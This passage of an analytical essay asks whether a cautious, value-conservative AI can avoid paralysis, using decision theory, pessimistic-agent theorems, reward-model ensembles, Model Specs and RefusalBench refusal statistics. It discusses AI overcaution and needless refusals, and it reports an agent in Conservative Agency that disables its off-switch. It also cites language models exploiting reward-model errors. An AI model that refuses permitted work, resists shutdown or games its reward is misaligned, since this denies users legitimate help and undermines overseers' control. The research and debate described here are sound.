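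A more technical charge of incoherence comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who proved in 2006 that a minimal version of the precautionary principle is inconsistent with three other conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic but rejects two of the premises. One is that a small enough change in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can always balance a change in the likelihood of ordinary outcomes. Boyer-Kassem argues that anyone who accepts the precautionary principle already denies this, because they think some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh.

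The other premise is Peterson's version of the principle, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. To put illustrative numbers on his example, suppose that one plan would kill the team in any of eight situations, each with a probability of 5%, while another would kill them in a single situation with a probability of 20%. The first plan has a 40% chance of killing them, twice that of the second. Peterson's version compares 5% with 20% and so favors the first plan, which no cautious person would choose.

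If Boyer-Kassem is right, an AI doesn't make a logical mistake merely by refusing to trade some outcomes for ordinary benefits. But he doesn't claim to have shown that the principle is coherent, and he doesn't answer Sunstein, who thinks the strong principle conflicts with itself and not just with other conditions on rational choice.

### Are an AI's omissions different from its acts?

The AI could also avoid the contradiction by holding itself responsible only for what it does, not for what it allows. Some defenders of the precautionary principle draw a similar distinction. Steel replies that this cannot justify regulation, because a government that bans a chemical is acting, and so does any harm the ban causes. His reply doesn't work against a value-conservative AI, whose caution usually consists of not acting.

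However, some of the reasons for excusing people's omissions don't apply to a superintelligence. People have their own lives to lead, and trying to prevent every preventable death would leave no time for them. A superintelligence that could do a million things at once would have much less of an excuse. Responsibility also depends on a person's job. People may forgive a stranger who stays on the beach while a child drowns, but not a lifeguard. An AI that looks after a hospital's patients is more like the lifeguard, so it couldn't be excused for staying silent if it noticed that a nurse was about to give a fatal dose.

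Still, dropping the distinction between acts and omissions altogether would be a mistake. An AI that counted them equally would have as much reason to stop other people's wrongdoing as to avoid its own, so it might read everyone's messages every night in case someone was planning a poisoning.

The better reason to distinguish acts from omissions is that an omission can leave a decision to someone else. A surgeon who respects a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood lets her patient die, but the patient has made the choice. An AI that withholds the dementia cure leaves the decision to patients only if they know the cure exists. Otherwise, it has made the decision for them. The water case differs because there will be nothing left to decide by morning.

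### What counts as doing nothing?

An AI that falls back on doing nothing needs to know what counts as doing nothing. This is fairly easy for an AI that only answers questions, because it can decline to answer. But an AI that runs an electricity grid is always in the position of a surgeon halfway through an operation, who can't just put down the scalpel and leave when doubts arise.

Suppose demand for power is about to exceed supply on the hottest day of the year, and the AI running a city's grid has one minute to cut off part of the city. It could cut off the offices, the poorer suburbs with the oldest wiring, or each district in turn. People disagree about which would be fair, so the AI abstains. If abstaining means sending no more commands, the whole grid may fail, including the supply to the hospitals. If it means carrying on as before, the AI will keep adjusting the flow of power every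 few seconds, which is hardly inaction, and its usual routine may not cover a shortage.

The AI could instead do whatever the grid's human operators would have done without it. That might work in its first year, but fifteen years later the operators have retired and the city has built a grid that nobody could run by hand. The AI would then have to guess what people would be doing in a city that never existed. Handing control back to people would fail for much the same reason, and one minute is too short to debate fairness.

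None of these options is neutral, so somebody has to choose the default in advance. The city council could approve an order in which districts lose power, and the AI could follow it whenever it has doubts. Many trains have a simpler default and brake if the driver lets go of a handle. Engineers chose it because a stopped train is usually safer than a runaway one, though not if it stops inside a burning tunnel. A stalled AI can likewise be harmless, but only in jobs where stopping is safe. A default can also go out of date. If a hospital has opened since the council approved the order, the AI should point this out before the next heat wave.

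### Which versions survive?

Sunstein's argument refutes any form of value conservatism that requires an AI to avoid every disputed option and counts abstention as an option. It also refutes the claim that an AI that abstains takes no side. Developers who build an AI to withhold disputed cures have chosen to let the disease continue until somebody decides otherwise, and they should be able to say why.

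The argument fails against an AI that has a specified default and needs permission to depart from it. This rule is consistent because the default is always allowed, but following it could still let a city drink poisoned water. The people who choose the default therefore have to defend it for each job the AI does and decide how bad it may become before the AI should stop relying on it.

An AI that compares the dangers of acting with those of abstaining also avoids the contradiction, as long as it can choose the less bad option when both are disputed. But to compare a changed temperament with untreated dementia, it has to give some weight to each, which partly answers the question that strict value conservatism was supposed to leave open.

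## How cautious can an agent be before it stops acting?

It is hard to say how much caution is too much for an AI described only in words. Computer scientists have also defined cautious agents mathematically, with a single number that sets how cautious an agent is. They can then prove what happens as that number rises and, in small experiments, find the point at which the agent stops doing anything useful.

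### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent, which plans for the worst case, is a reinforcement learner. It receives a reward after each action and tries to collect as much as it can over time. Because it doesn't know how its world works, it keeps a list of world-models, each with a probability that the agent updates as evidence comes in. Each model predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any course of action.

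A parameter called β, between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent keeps world-models, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, and ignores the rest. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of the models it kept is highest, a rule called maximin.

Suppose a hospital's AI has to choose between a new treatment method and a known one, and has three world-models:

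- The success model has a probability of 0.90, and the new method pays 10 under it.
- The modest model has a probability of 0.08, and the new method pays 6.
- The disaster model has a probability of 0.02, and the new method pays −100.

The known method pays 4 under all three. (Rewards in Cohen and Hutter's mathematics run from 0 to 1, but rescaling these figures would not change any of the choices.)

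| β | Models the AI considers | Worst case, new method | Worst case, known method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Success | 10 | 4 | New |
| 0.95 | Success, modest | 6 | 4 | New |
| 0.99 | Success, modest, disaster | −100 | 4 | Known |

An AI that averaged over the models would value the new method at 9 + 0.48 − 2 = 7.48 and would use it.

The pessimistic AI's choice changes abruptly when β reaches 0.98. Below 0.98, the AI ignores the disaster model completely, and would do so even if the model predicted −1,000,000. At 0.98 and above, the disaster model determines the choice. It would still do so if it predicted 3 instead of −100, in which case the AI would give up an average payoff of 9.54 for a certain 4. So β controls how improbable a possibility must be before the AI ignores it, regardless of how much is at stake.

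Pessimism alone doesn't stop this agent from acting, because some policy always has the best worst case. It gets stuck only when every policy has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward. It then lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or an existing policy that people trust to be safe.

The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better. It randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behavior, favoring more probable ones. If, under that draw, the mentor would beat the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses.

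At β = 0.99, the hospital's AI might draw the success model and a mentor who would use the new method. It would then compare 10 with 4 plus the random margin, and would sometimes let the mentor go ahead. Suppose the disaster model predicts a disaster in half of all uses, and the mentor uses the method twice without a disaster. If the AI learns nothing else from the results, the disaster model's probability falls from 2% to about 0.5%. The other two models' probabilities now add up to more than 0.99, so the AI adopts the new method even though β hasn't changed.

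### What the theorems promise

Cohen and Hutter prove two main results, one about performance and one about safety. The first is that, in the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's policy would from the same point, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. This holds for any β below 1, so it applies even to an extremely pessimistic agent.

The proof assumes that the agent's list of world-models includes the true world, that its guesses about the mentor include the mentor's real behavior, and that every reward it actually receives is above some fixed positive minimum. The first assumption is mild in theory, because the list can include every world that a computer could simulate, but no real computer could evaluate all the models on such a list.

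The theorem also sets no deadline, so the agent might defer to its mentor for a very long time. It compares the agent with the mentor "from the same point", so an agent that had already wrecked the hospital would only have to do as well as the mentor could after the damage. A mentor who never did anything would set a very low standard.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes such an event unless the mentor has caused it first. Designers need only a limit on how much computation it would take to check whether the event has happened, and a list of world-models that includes every model within a corresponding limit. They don't have to define the event or even be able to recognize it.

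Suppose the event is that every patient in the hospital dies. The proof relies on one of the agent's world-models, the "doom model", which matches the true one exactly except that it predicts zero reward forever after that event. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against the doom model, so its probability remains a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the doom model. Any plan that would kill the patients then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

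Let w be the true model's initial probability, and let c be the doom model's initial probability as a fraction of w. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, then β = 0.99 gives an upper limit of 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 1% requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control could make w much larger before the agent starts acting. If it raised w to 0.5, β = 0.9995 would be enough for the 1% limit.

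This theorem applies equally to good and bad events. The first cure for dementia would be as unprecedented as the first massacre by an AI, and the agent has a world-model in which the cure leads to zero reward forever. If β is high enough to rule out the massacre, it may well rule out the cure too, unless the mentor takes the decisive step. This would seriously limit a superintelligence, since people would want one mainly for things that no mentor could do.

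The agent can still do better than its mentor at things the mentor already does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads pays 1, tails pays one half, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. For realistic tasks, they argue only informally that people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen, and that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit them. This seems plausible, but in the example above a β of 0.99 guaranteed nothing. Cohen has said it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe.

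*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) also develops a pessimistic agent that only imitates a person. If that person is unlikely to cause some event, Cohen can put a limit on the probability that the imitator causes it. But the imitator is less likely to outperform the person it copies.

When a value question is unsettled, two of an agent's world-models could predict the same effects of the dementia cure on patients but different rewards. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would then withhold the cure. But if the mentor gave the cure to a few patients and high rewards followed, the agent's doubt would disappear, even if people still disagreed about the new temperament. The agent would learn what the people who control its reward approve of, but this doesn't settle whether they are right.

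*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has a more direct rule for when to ask. The agent follows its usual algorithm if its situation is close enough to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor for help. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. Under this rule, the agent could fail to ask for help during Armstrong's brainwashing conversation, because the conversation would resemble situations it has already asked about.

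### Being pessimistic about fewer things

Experiments show more directly what an agent loses by being pessimistic. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) simulated a slot machine with ten levers. The payouts depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, one of 1,024 possibilities. If a single payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous.

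A guardrail checked each lever before the agent could pull it, and blocked the lever if the estimated risk of explosion was above a limit under any theory that was still plausible. If it blocked all ten levers, the game ended.

When the guardrail treated even improbable theories as plausible, it blocked almost everything. The agent rarely died but earned very little, even when the researchers raised the risk limit. When the guardrail considered only the most probable theories, it blocked few levers and explosions were frequent. Intermediate settings did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over all the theories.

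Allowing a 10% risk of explosion per pull led to many explosions, even when the guardrail used the true theory. If all 25 pulls in a game carried that risk, the chance of at least one explosion would be 93%. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as the first open problem, and suggest that a mentor could help.

Cohen discusses the same drawback in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. In this approach, an adversary, a separate part of the training process, builds the world-model in which the agent trains. This model has to fit the evidence nearly as well as the best model does, but within that limit it gives the agent as little reward as possible. If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent can't act.

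More evidence that certain actions turn out fine would help, as would a mentor. Developers could also make the bad models more complicated, so that the adversary could no longer use them, and then reduce the pessimism. The remedy Cohen singles out as promising is to be pessimistic only about selected questions. For example, an AI could assume the worst about whether it is lying, but average over the possibilities about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

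Suppose the disaster model in the hospital example predicts −100 because in that model God punishes anyone who uses the new method. An AI that averaged over whether God does this would value the method at 7.48 and go ahead. Now suppose the model predicts −100 because using the method would mean lying to patients. An AI that was pessimistic about lying would choose the known method, even though the numbers are the same.

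A value-conservative AI has to be pessimistic about the right questions, and these are difficult to choose. If it is pessimistic about whether anybody might dispute an action, it will be paralysed again, because there is nearly always a plausible theory on which somebody would. It could do much more if it were pessimistic only about a narrower question, such as whether an action will permanently change people's temperament without their consent.

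However, a list of such questions can be incomplete, just as a list of poisons can. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem was attractive because it didn't require a list. Selective pessimism gives up some of that protection so that the agent can act. This is probably a good trade for most uses, but less so for a superintelligence, whose most dangerous options may be ones that nobody has thought of.

### From the minimum to the maximum

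Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a different kind of caution, for an AI that works somewhat like the human brain. Such an AI assembles each plan from familiar pieces and has a learned reaction to each piece. For example, a person considering diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five has a positive reaction to "I will save lives" and a negative one to "I will cause a death". Byrnes asks how an AI should combine such reactions into a single score.

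He describes a range of answers. The most aggressive is the maximum, which makes a plan attractive if any piece of it is. The mean is in the middle. The most conservative is the minimum, under which a single unattractive piece in effect rules out the plan. Suppose an AI's reactions to the dementia cure are +9 for restoring memory, +8 for ending distress and −3 for changing temperament. The maximum is 9, the mean about 4.7 and the minimum −3. If doing nothing scores 0, the AI releases the cure under the maximum or the mean but not under the minimum.

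Byrnes warns that an AI that judges each plan by its lowest-scoring aspect may do nothing, because every plan seems too uncertain or risky. Greater intelligence could make this worse, because each new aspect the AI notices can lower a plan's minimum score but never raise it, whereas a mean can move either way.

The default also contributes to the stall. Byrnes thinks the AI needs "do nothing" as an automatically acceptable choice when every plan is unpalatable. If the AI scored doing nothing the same way as its other plans, its reaction to letting patients get worse might be −8. The cure would then have the better minimum, so the AI would release it.

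Language model training already involves something very like this range. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so some developers use several reward models and combine their scores. These are competing scores for the same answer, whereas Byrnes's reactions concern different pieces of a plan.

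Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers everything from the mean to the minimum:

combined score = −T × log(average of e<sup>−r/T</sup>)

Here r is the score from each reward model and T sets the level of caution, with lower values more cautious. Suppose eight reward models score an answer 10 and two score it 0. The mean is 8. The formula gives about 7.9 when T is 100, 5.9 when T is 5 and 1.6 when T is 1, and approaches the minimum score of 0 as T falls further. Changing a sign in the formula produces the optimistic half of the range.

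One common shortcut, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the reward models from their mean score, can be more pessimistic than the minimum. With the same ten scores and T at 1, it gives about −0.9, lower than any of the scores. Hahami and colleagues also note an earlier finding that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the reward models are too few or too similar. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the minimum, in a method that trains a language model directly on people's preferences.

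Pessimism can also make a language model more useful. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, write up to 512 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, and a reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Accuracy reached 79.3% with fewer answers but fell to 71.5% with all 512, because the larger pool contained more wrong answers that scored highly. One of these was a long, detailed calculation about laundry that reached the wrong result.

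To correct this, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. This network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its error from the answer's score as a penalty. Accuracy with 512 answers rose to 81.1%. In a separate test of different penalty strengths, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% at a strength of 0.8. It fell only to 79.8% when the system chose the most typical answer without using the reward model.

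Too much pessimism did little damage here because the system always had to give one of the 512 answers, and the penalty could only change which one it gave. If declining to answer had been an option with a score of its own, a large enough penalty could have made the system decline every time. The problems also had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well pessimism works when people disagree about which answer is right.

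### How bad is a stall?

Cohen calls too much pessimism a "graceful failure" rather than a catastrophic one. Byrnes largely agrees, saying that an AI paralyzed by indecision isn't dangerous unless someone has foolishly put it in charge of an emergency, such as a burning airplane. An early AI that sometimes got stuck could still invent new technology and help design a better, safer successor.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, is more worried about paralysis and describes a robot that keeps planning but never acts. One cause is that committing to a plan carries a penalty, so waiting another moment always looks slightly better. Suppose the penalty is 2 for committing and 1 for each minute of waiting. A robot that compares only these two numbers will wait every time, and after an hour it will have accumulated a penalty of 60 to avoid a penalty of 2. If someone needs rescuing, the delay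 can also allow them to come to harm.

Howard's remedies include having the robot stick to a plan for a short time and letting it switch only when another plan is clearly better. These should help a robot that can't choose between two nearly equal routes, but they wouldn't help an AI that has stopped because people disagree about what it should do.

Byrnes and Howard are mostly thinking of different jobs for the AI, and stopping is safe in only some of them. But even a damaging stall usually leaves people able to switch the AI off and try again, which may be impossible after a catastrophe. Cohen and Byrnes therefore seem right to prefer a stall to a catastrophe.

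Byrnes also worries about how developers would respond if the AI were always paralyzed. They would presumably turn its caution down little by little until it started doing useful things, and nobody would know whether the remaining caution was enough.

With the hospital's AI, the developers might start with a β of 0.99999 and find that it never uses the new method. They try 0.999 and then 0.99, with the same result. At 0.97 the AI uses the method, so they stop there. They have found a setting at which the AI is useful, but they haven't tested whether it is safe. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, as before, the formula from the safety theorem now gives a limit of 30, which is too high to guarantee anything.

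The developers' experience would also mislead them, because they would see every stall, but an unsafe setting might look fine for years before the first disaster. Competition from less cautious systems would give them another reason to keep lowering β.

The same problem appeared on a small scale in the late 2010s, when several research groups tried to limit an AI's side effects by penalizing it for changing its surroundings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) explains why a penalty might work better than a strict ban. An agent that must never make its starting situation unreachable can't make an omelette, however large the reward, because it can't unbreak the eggs. But in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a penalty led agents to destroy newly formed patterns in a simulated world, because this brought the world closer to how it had started.

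*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested agents in tiny grid worlds, most of which offered a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Each action carried a penalty, scaled by a parameter λ, for how much it changed the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue nothing else, so the net reward was 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 this was 0.33, which gave the agent a reason to go to the goal, but at any λ above 1 it was negative and the agent never went.

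Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which would reduce the risk of deploying one that isn't conservative enough. Byrnes worries about this procedure, and one of their results supports him. In one of the worlds, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch. A simple version of the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but in that range it never reached a goal. Developers who lowered λ until this agent did something useful would have ended up with an agent that disabled its off-switch.

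Another version compared the effects of acting and doing nothing over nine steps instead of one. At λ = 0.67, it left the switch alone and still completed its tasks in the other worlds. It succeeded because it had a better way of measuring an action's effects, which the designers could not have found by adjusting λ.

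## Can caution be matched to stakes and irreversibility?

Cohen and Hutter's β sets a single level of caution for everything an agent does. Graded caution instead rises with the stakes and irreversibility of each action. An AI with graded caution could choose a hospital's lunch menu without asking anyone, even though people disagree about eating meat, but it would stop before giving a hundred million people a permanent new temperament. If this works, the paralysis objection's premise that the AI always abstains is false.

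### The value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 explain why irreversible actions call for extra caution, even from someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness that people could either preserve or develop. If people preserve it, they can still develop it later, when they will probably know more about what it is worth, but they can't get it back once they develop it. Preserving it therefore has an additional benefit, its option value, which a comparison of today's best estimates leaves out. Claude Henry, another economist, independently reached a similar result, showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too readily.

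Suppose an AI can take a disputed action that is worth +100 if people later approve of it and −100 if they don't. The chance that they will approve is 0.6. The AI could also wait until people have decided and act only if they approve, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. In another version, people can undo the action if they dislike it, which limits the loss to 10.

| Choice | If people approve (0.6) | If they don't (0.4) | Expected value |
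|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, permanently | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait, then act only if people approve | 90 | 0 | 54 |
| Act now, undo it if people object | 100 | −10 | 56 |

The AI should wait if the action is permanent, but act at once if people can undo it. In general, waiting is better when

chance of approval × cost of delay < chance of disapproval × loss if people disapprove.

With a permanent action, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so waiting is worse than acting if the delay loses more than about 67 of the 100 points. With the reversible action, the right-hand side is only 4, so waiting is worse if the delay loses more than about 7 points.

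The example also assumes that waiting produces an answer. Arrow and Fisher's planners could expect to learn more about the wilderness, but people might still disagree about a dementia cure after twenty years of debate. Suppose the AI waits and, if people still haven't decided, takes the permanent action anyway. Acting late without an answer is worth 54 − 40 = 14, so waiting beats acting now only if the chance of getting an answer is above 15%. If the AI would drop the action instead, the chance has to be above 37%.

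Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but defends a narrower one for irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argues that governments should sometimes pay extra to avoid such harm while they learn more, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares later. But there is a limit to how much they should pay. In the example, waiting would be worth 60 if it were free and acting now is worth 20, so keeping the choice open is worth at most 40.

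### What developers tell their agents

Developers already give their models rules of this kind. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay of stopping, such as making choices that people can easily reverse. Anthropic wants it to be especially careful just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

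The constitution also contains a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Claude can always respect all of these limits at once by refusing. Anthropic adds that refusing is never automatically safe in other respects, so Claude still has to weigh this default against the alternatives.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The new version combines firm safety boundaries with attention to the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

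Agents often have to fill in details that a user left out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents doing this on their own while carefully controlling side effects. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to identify which actions were sensitive to their assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. Under a rule like this, an agent tidying a folder could rename files freely but would ask before deleting a file that had no other copy.

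Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new Spec also tells models to check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection. A model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made. This is close to the requirement that Christiano thought would put an AI at an enormous disadvantage.

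Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also regrets that OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. That seems reasonable when the side effect is the loss of one of the user's own files. It would be a poor rule for the dementia cure, because patients who can accept a change in their own temperament can't accept a more trusting society on behalf of their neighbors. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI also concedes its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

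Training may even push agents away from caution. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that developers' usual tests reward agents for carrying on when they should stop. They cite a finding that some graders give zero points both to a web agent that abstains and to one that leaks someone's credit card number.

Their remedy is a check that can block an agent's next action and send it to get what it lacks:

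- If the request leaves out necessary information, the agent asks for it. Told to "give Sarah a bonus", it would ask which Sarah and how much.
- If the agent can't confirm something it is relying on, such as whether its last action worked, it runs one limited test and hands over to a person if that fails.
- If the action would create a commitment or have a high impact, the agent explains the consequences and asks for explicit approval.

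Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on 144 scenarios with seven model families. The checks blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, and usability was 75% to 92% in scenarios where the agent had authorization. They also found that developers can adjust the tradeoff between safety and usability.

These checks might not stop the dementia cure. A doctor could name the patient, confirm the diagnosis and approve the dose, and informed people would still disagree about whether anyone should receive the cure. An AI would also need a check that can recognize disputed values.

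### Needed and needless refusals

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models make a simpler distinction, between safe and dangerous requests in biology. It uses 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein-design work, each on a different protein. In one set, the model is asked to design a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents. Weidener and colleagues call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use, the last meaning the work could serve research or harm.

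Fifteen separate prompts ask for help with something plainly harmful and mention no medical or defensive purpose. A model that didn't refuse these would deserve little credit for answering the benign ones. The researchers gave each of 19 models every prompt five times, and three other language models classified most of the answers to the main prompts.

Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which the company behind the benchmark maintains, includes some models that it tested later. Nine of the models refused at least 95% of the plainly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on the other prompts were:

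| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% |

Two of the three judges for Opus 4.8 were different, so its figures are less comparable. The tests date from May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

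Grok and Kimi both refused the plainly dangerous prompts all 75 times, but Kimi also refused 91% of the benign ones, compared with 3% for Grok. Kimi's extra refusals therefore gained nothing on this measure of safety. Opus 4.7 also gained nothing by refusing more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, which already refused every dual-use prompt. A low refusal rate isn't evidence of good judgment either, since Mistral Large 3 refused almost no benign prompts but only one of the 75 dangerous attempts.

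Some needless refusals may have little to do with how well a model can judge stakes. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models gave the same kind of reason, which suggests they were a few standard refusals rather than the result of reasoning about each case. A better filter might prevent many of the needless ones without any change to the model.

Refusing even 3% of harmless requests can be disruptive. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a model with Grok's rates would refuse about 30 harmless requests for every dangerous one, and a model with Kimi's would refuse about 909. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal can stop an entire automated research project. If each of twenty steps had an independent 3% chance of a refusal, the project would finish only about 54% of the time.

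The benchmark shows that a model can reject dangerous requests without rejecting most of the harmless ones. But the researchers could measure this only because they knew the right answers in advance. They used public lists of dangerous organisms and chose the 15 dangerous prompts so that knowledgeable reviewers would agree that a model should refuse them. Nobody has a comparable list of unsettled value questions.

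The dual-use prompts are closer to what a value-conservative AI would face, because a molecule that binds to a toxin could lead to an antidote. Gemini refused 17% of them and Grok 82%, although both reliably refused the plainly dangerous prompts. Applied Scientific Intelligence counts a higher refusal rate on dual-use prompts as better. A researcher working on antidotes might disagree, and more testing of the models wouldn't settle the disagreement.

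### Inaction can be irreversible too

A rule to wait before doing anything irreversible is not much use when waiting is also irreversible. Doctors can give a deaf child a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve. Some Deaf people object when parents choose this for a child who could grow up using sign language. Parents could wait until the child is old enough to decide, but people learn to understand speech through an implant much more easily in early childhood. At fifteen, the child can still choose the implant, but it will probably do far less good.

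Sunstein recognizes that both acting and failing to act can cause irreversible losses. A government that delays cutting greenhouse gas emissions may permanently damage the climate, but it also can't recover the money it spends on cutting them. An AI therefore has to compare what people would permanently lose if it acted with what they would permanently lose if it didn't, rather than check only whether the action is irreversible.

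The earlier formula can handle this because it counts what is lost by waiting, including permanent losses. Suppose the permanent action is releasing the dementia cure, and each year of delay destroys a quarter of the remaining benefit because patients die or get worse. If people need three years to make up their minds, waiting is worth about 25, which is more than the 20 for acting now. If they need four years, waiting is worth about 19, and the AI should not wait. An AI that graded its caution this way would sometimes release a cure that people were still arguing about, which many supporters of value conservatism would presumably find hard to accept.

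The AI could shorten the wait by first offering the cure to a thousand volunteers. This trial would show whether patients and their families were glad of the change, but not what would happen to a country's politics if much of the population became more trusting. People might learn that only after it had happened. This weakens the case for waiting, because Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on people learning something while they wait.

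### Small reversible steps

Suppose the dementia cure is a daily pill whose effects wear off within a week. Every dose is reversible, so an AI that judged one dose at a time might give it to anyone who asked. After fifteen years on the pill, though, a patient may have sold her business, remarried and made friends who never knew her old temperament. Her dementia would also return if she stopped. By then the change is permanent in practice, even though she could have reversed it after any of the first few hundred doses.

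The pill also makes her more trusting, which could affect whether she wants to stop taking it. The value of 56 for a reversible action depends on people undoing it when they should. If the action makes them less likely to object, the AI should treat it as less reversible than it looks.

Something similar already happens with software agents. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite earlier research in which tool calls that were safe on their own caused harm in sequence, because no step checked whether the previous one had succeeded.

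An AI that asks for approval only before actions with a possible loss above 10 could take a thousand actions with a possible loss of 1 each and never ask, although the losses could add up to 1,000. An obvious remedy is to keep a running total of possible losses since the last approval and ask each time it reaches 10. The AI would then ask a hundred times, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't paralyze it.

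Keeping the total is harder when the steps come from different systems. A thousand AIs could each take one of those actions and stay far below the limit, so somebody would have to track their combined effect. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec forbids models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That should help against an agent that deliberately splits up a forbidden task, but it doesn't cover systems that contribute to the same change without knowing about one another.

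A running total could also stop changes that people would rather let happen. Families in many countries have become much smaller over the past two centuries, mostly through private decisions that no public body approved. Few people would have wanted an AI doctor to stop prescribing contraceptives until the public had voted on the ideal family size. The AI would need to distinguish trends that people are choosing from trends that it is imposing on them, and a trend will often be partly both.

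### Who decides what is at stake?

The AI can't rate the stakes of the hospital's lunch menu as low without taking a side on how much the suffering of chickens matters. People who think it matters a great deal may regard the menu as one of the most serious decisions the AI makes, while others would be baffled if the AI asked about it. The menu also seemed an easy case because the hospital could change it the next day, but a hospital that serves 500 portions of chicken a day might use 125 chickens, or about 45,000 a year, and changing the menu won't undo their deaths.

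This problem doesn't arise with every disputed action. Supporters and critics of the dementia cure could agree that it would change society permanently, so both would have reason to want the AI to ask. Whether an action is reversible is also often a factual question. Graded caution works fairly well when people agree about how much is at stake, even if they disagree about what to do, but it works badly when they disagree about whether anything important is at stake, as they do with the chickens.

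Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would use a policy for each tool, rather than the model's own judgment, to determine which actions count as high-impact. An advantage is that people can read and change the policy. The hospital's managers might well require approval for surgery and large payments, but they would probably never think to require it for lunch.

If the AI used the highest stakes that any informed person would defend, it would again ask about nearly everything. If it used the lowest, it would ignore the chickens. Any figure in between would give some weight to both views about chickens, and the AI or its developers would have to decide how much.

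## Should an AI act under moral uncertainty instead of abstaining?

An AI that gives some weight to both views about chickens needs a rule for combining them. Philosophers have proposed several such rules for people who are unsure what they ought to do.

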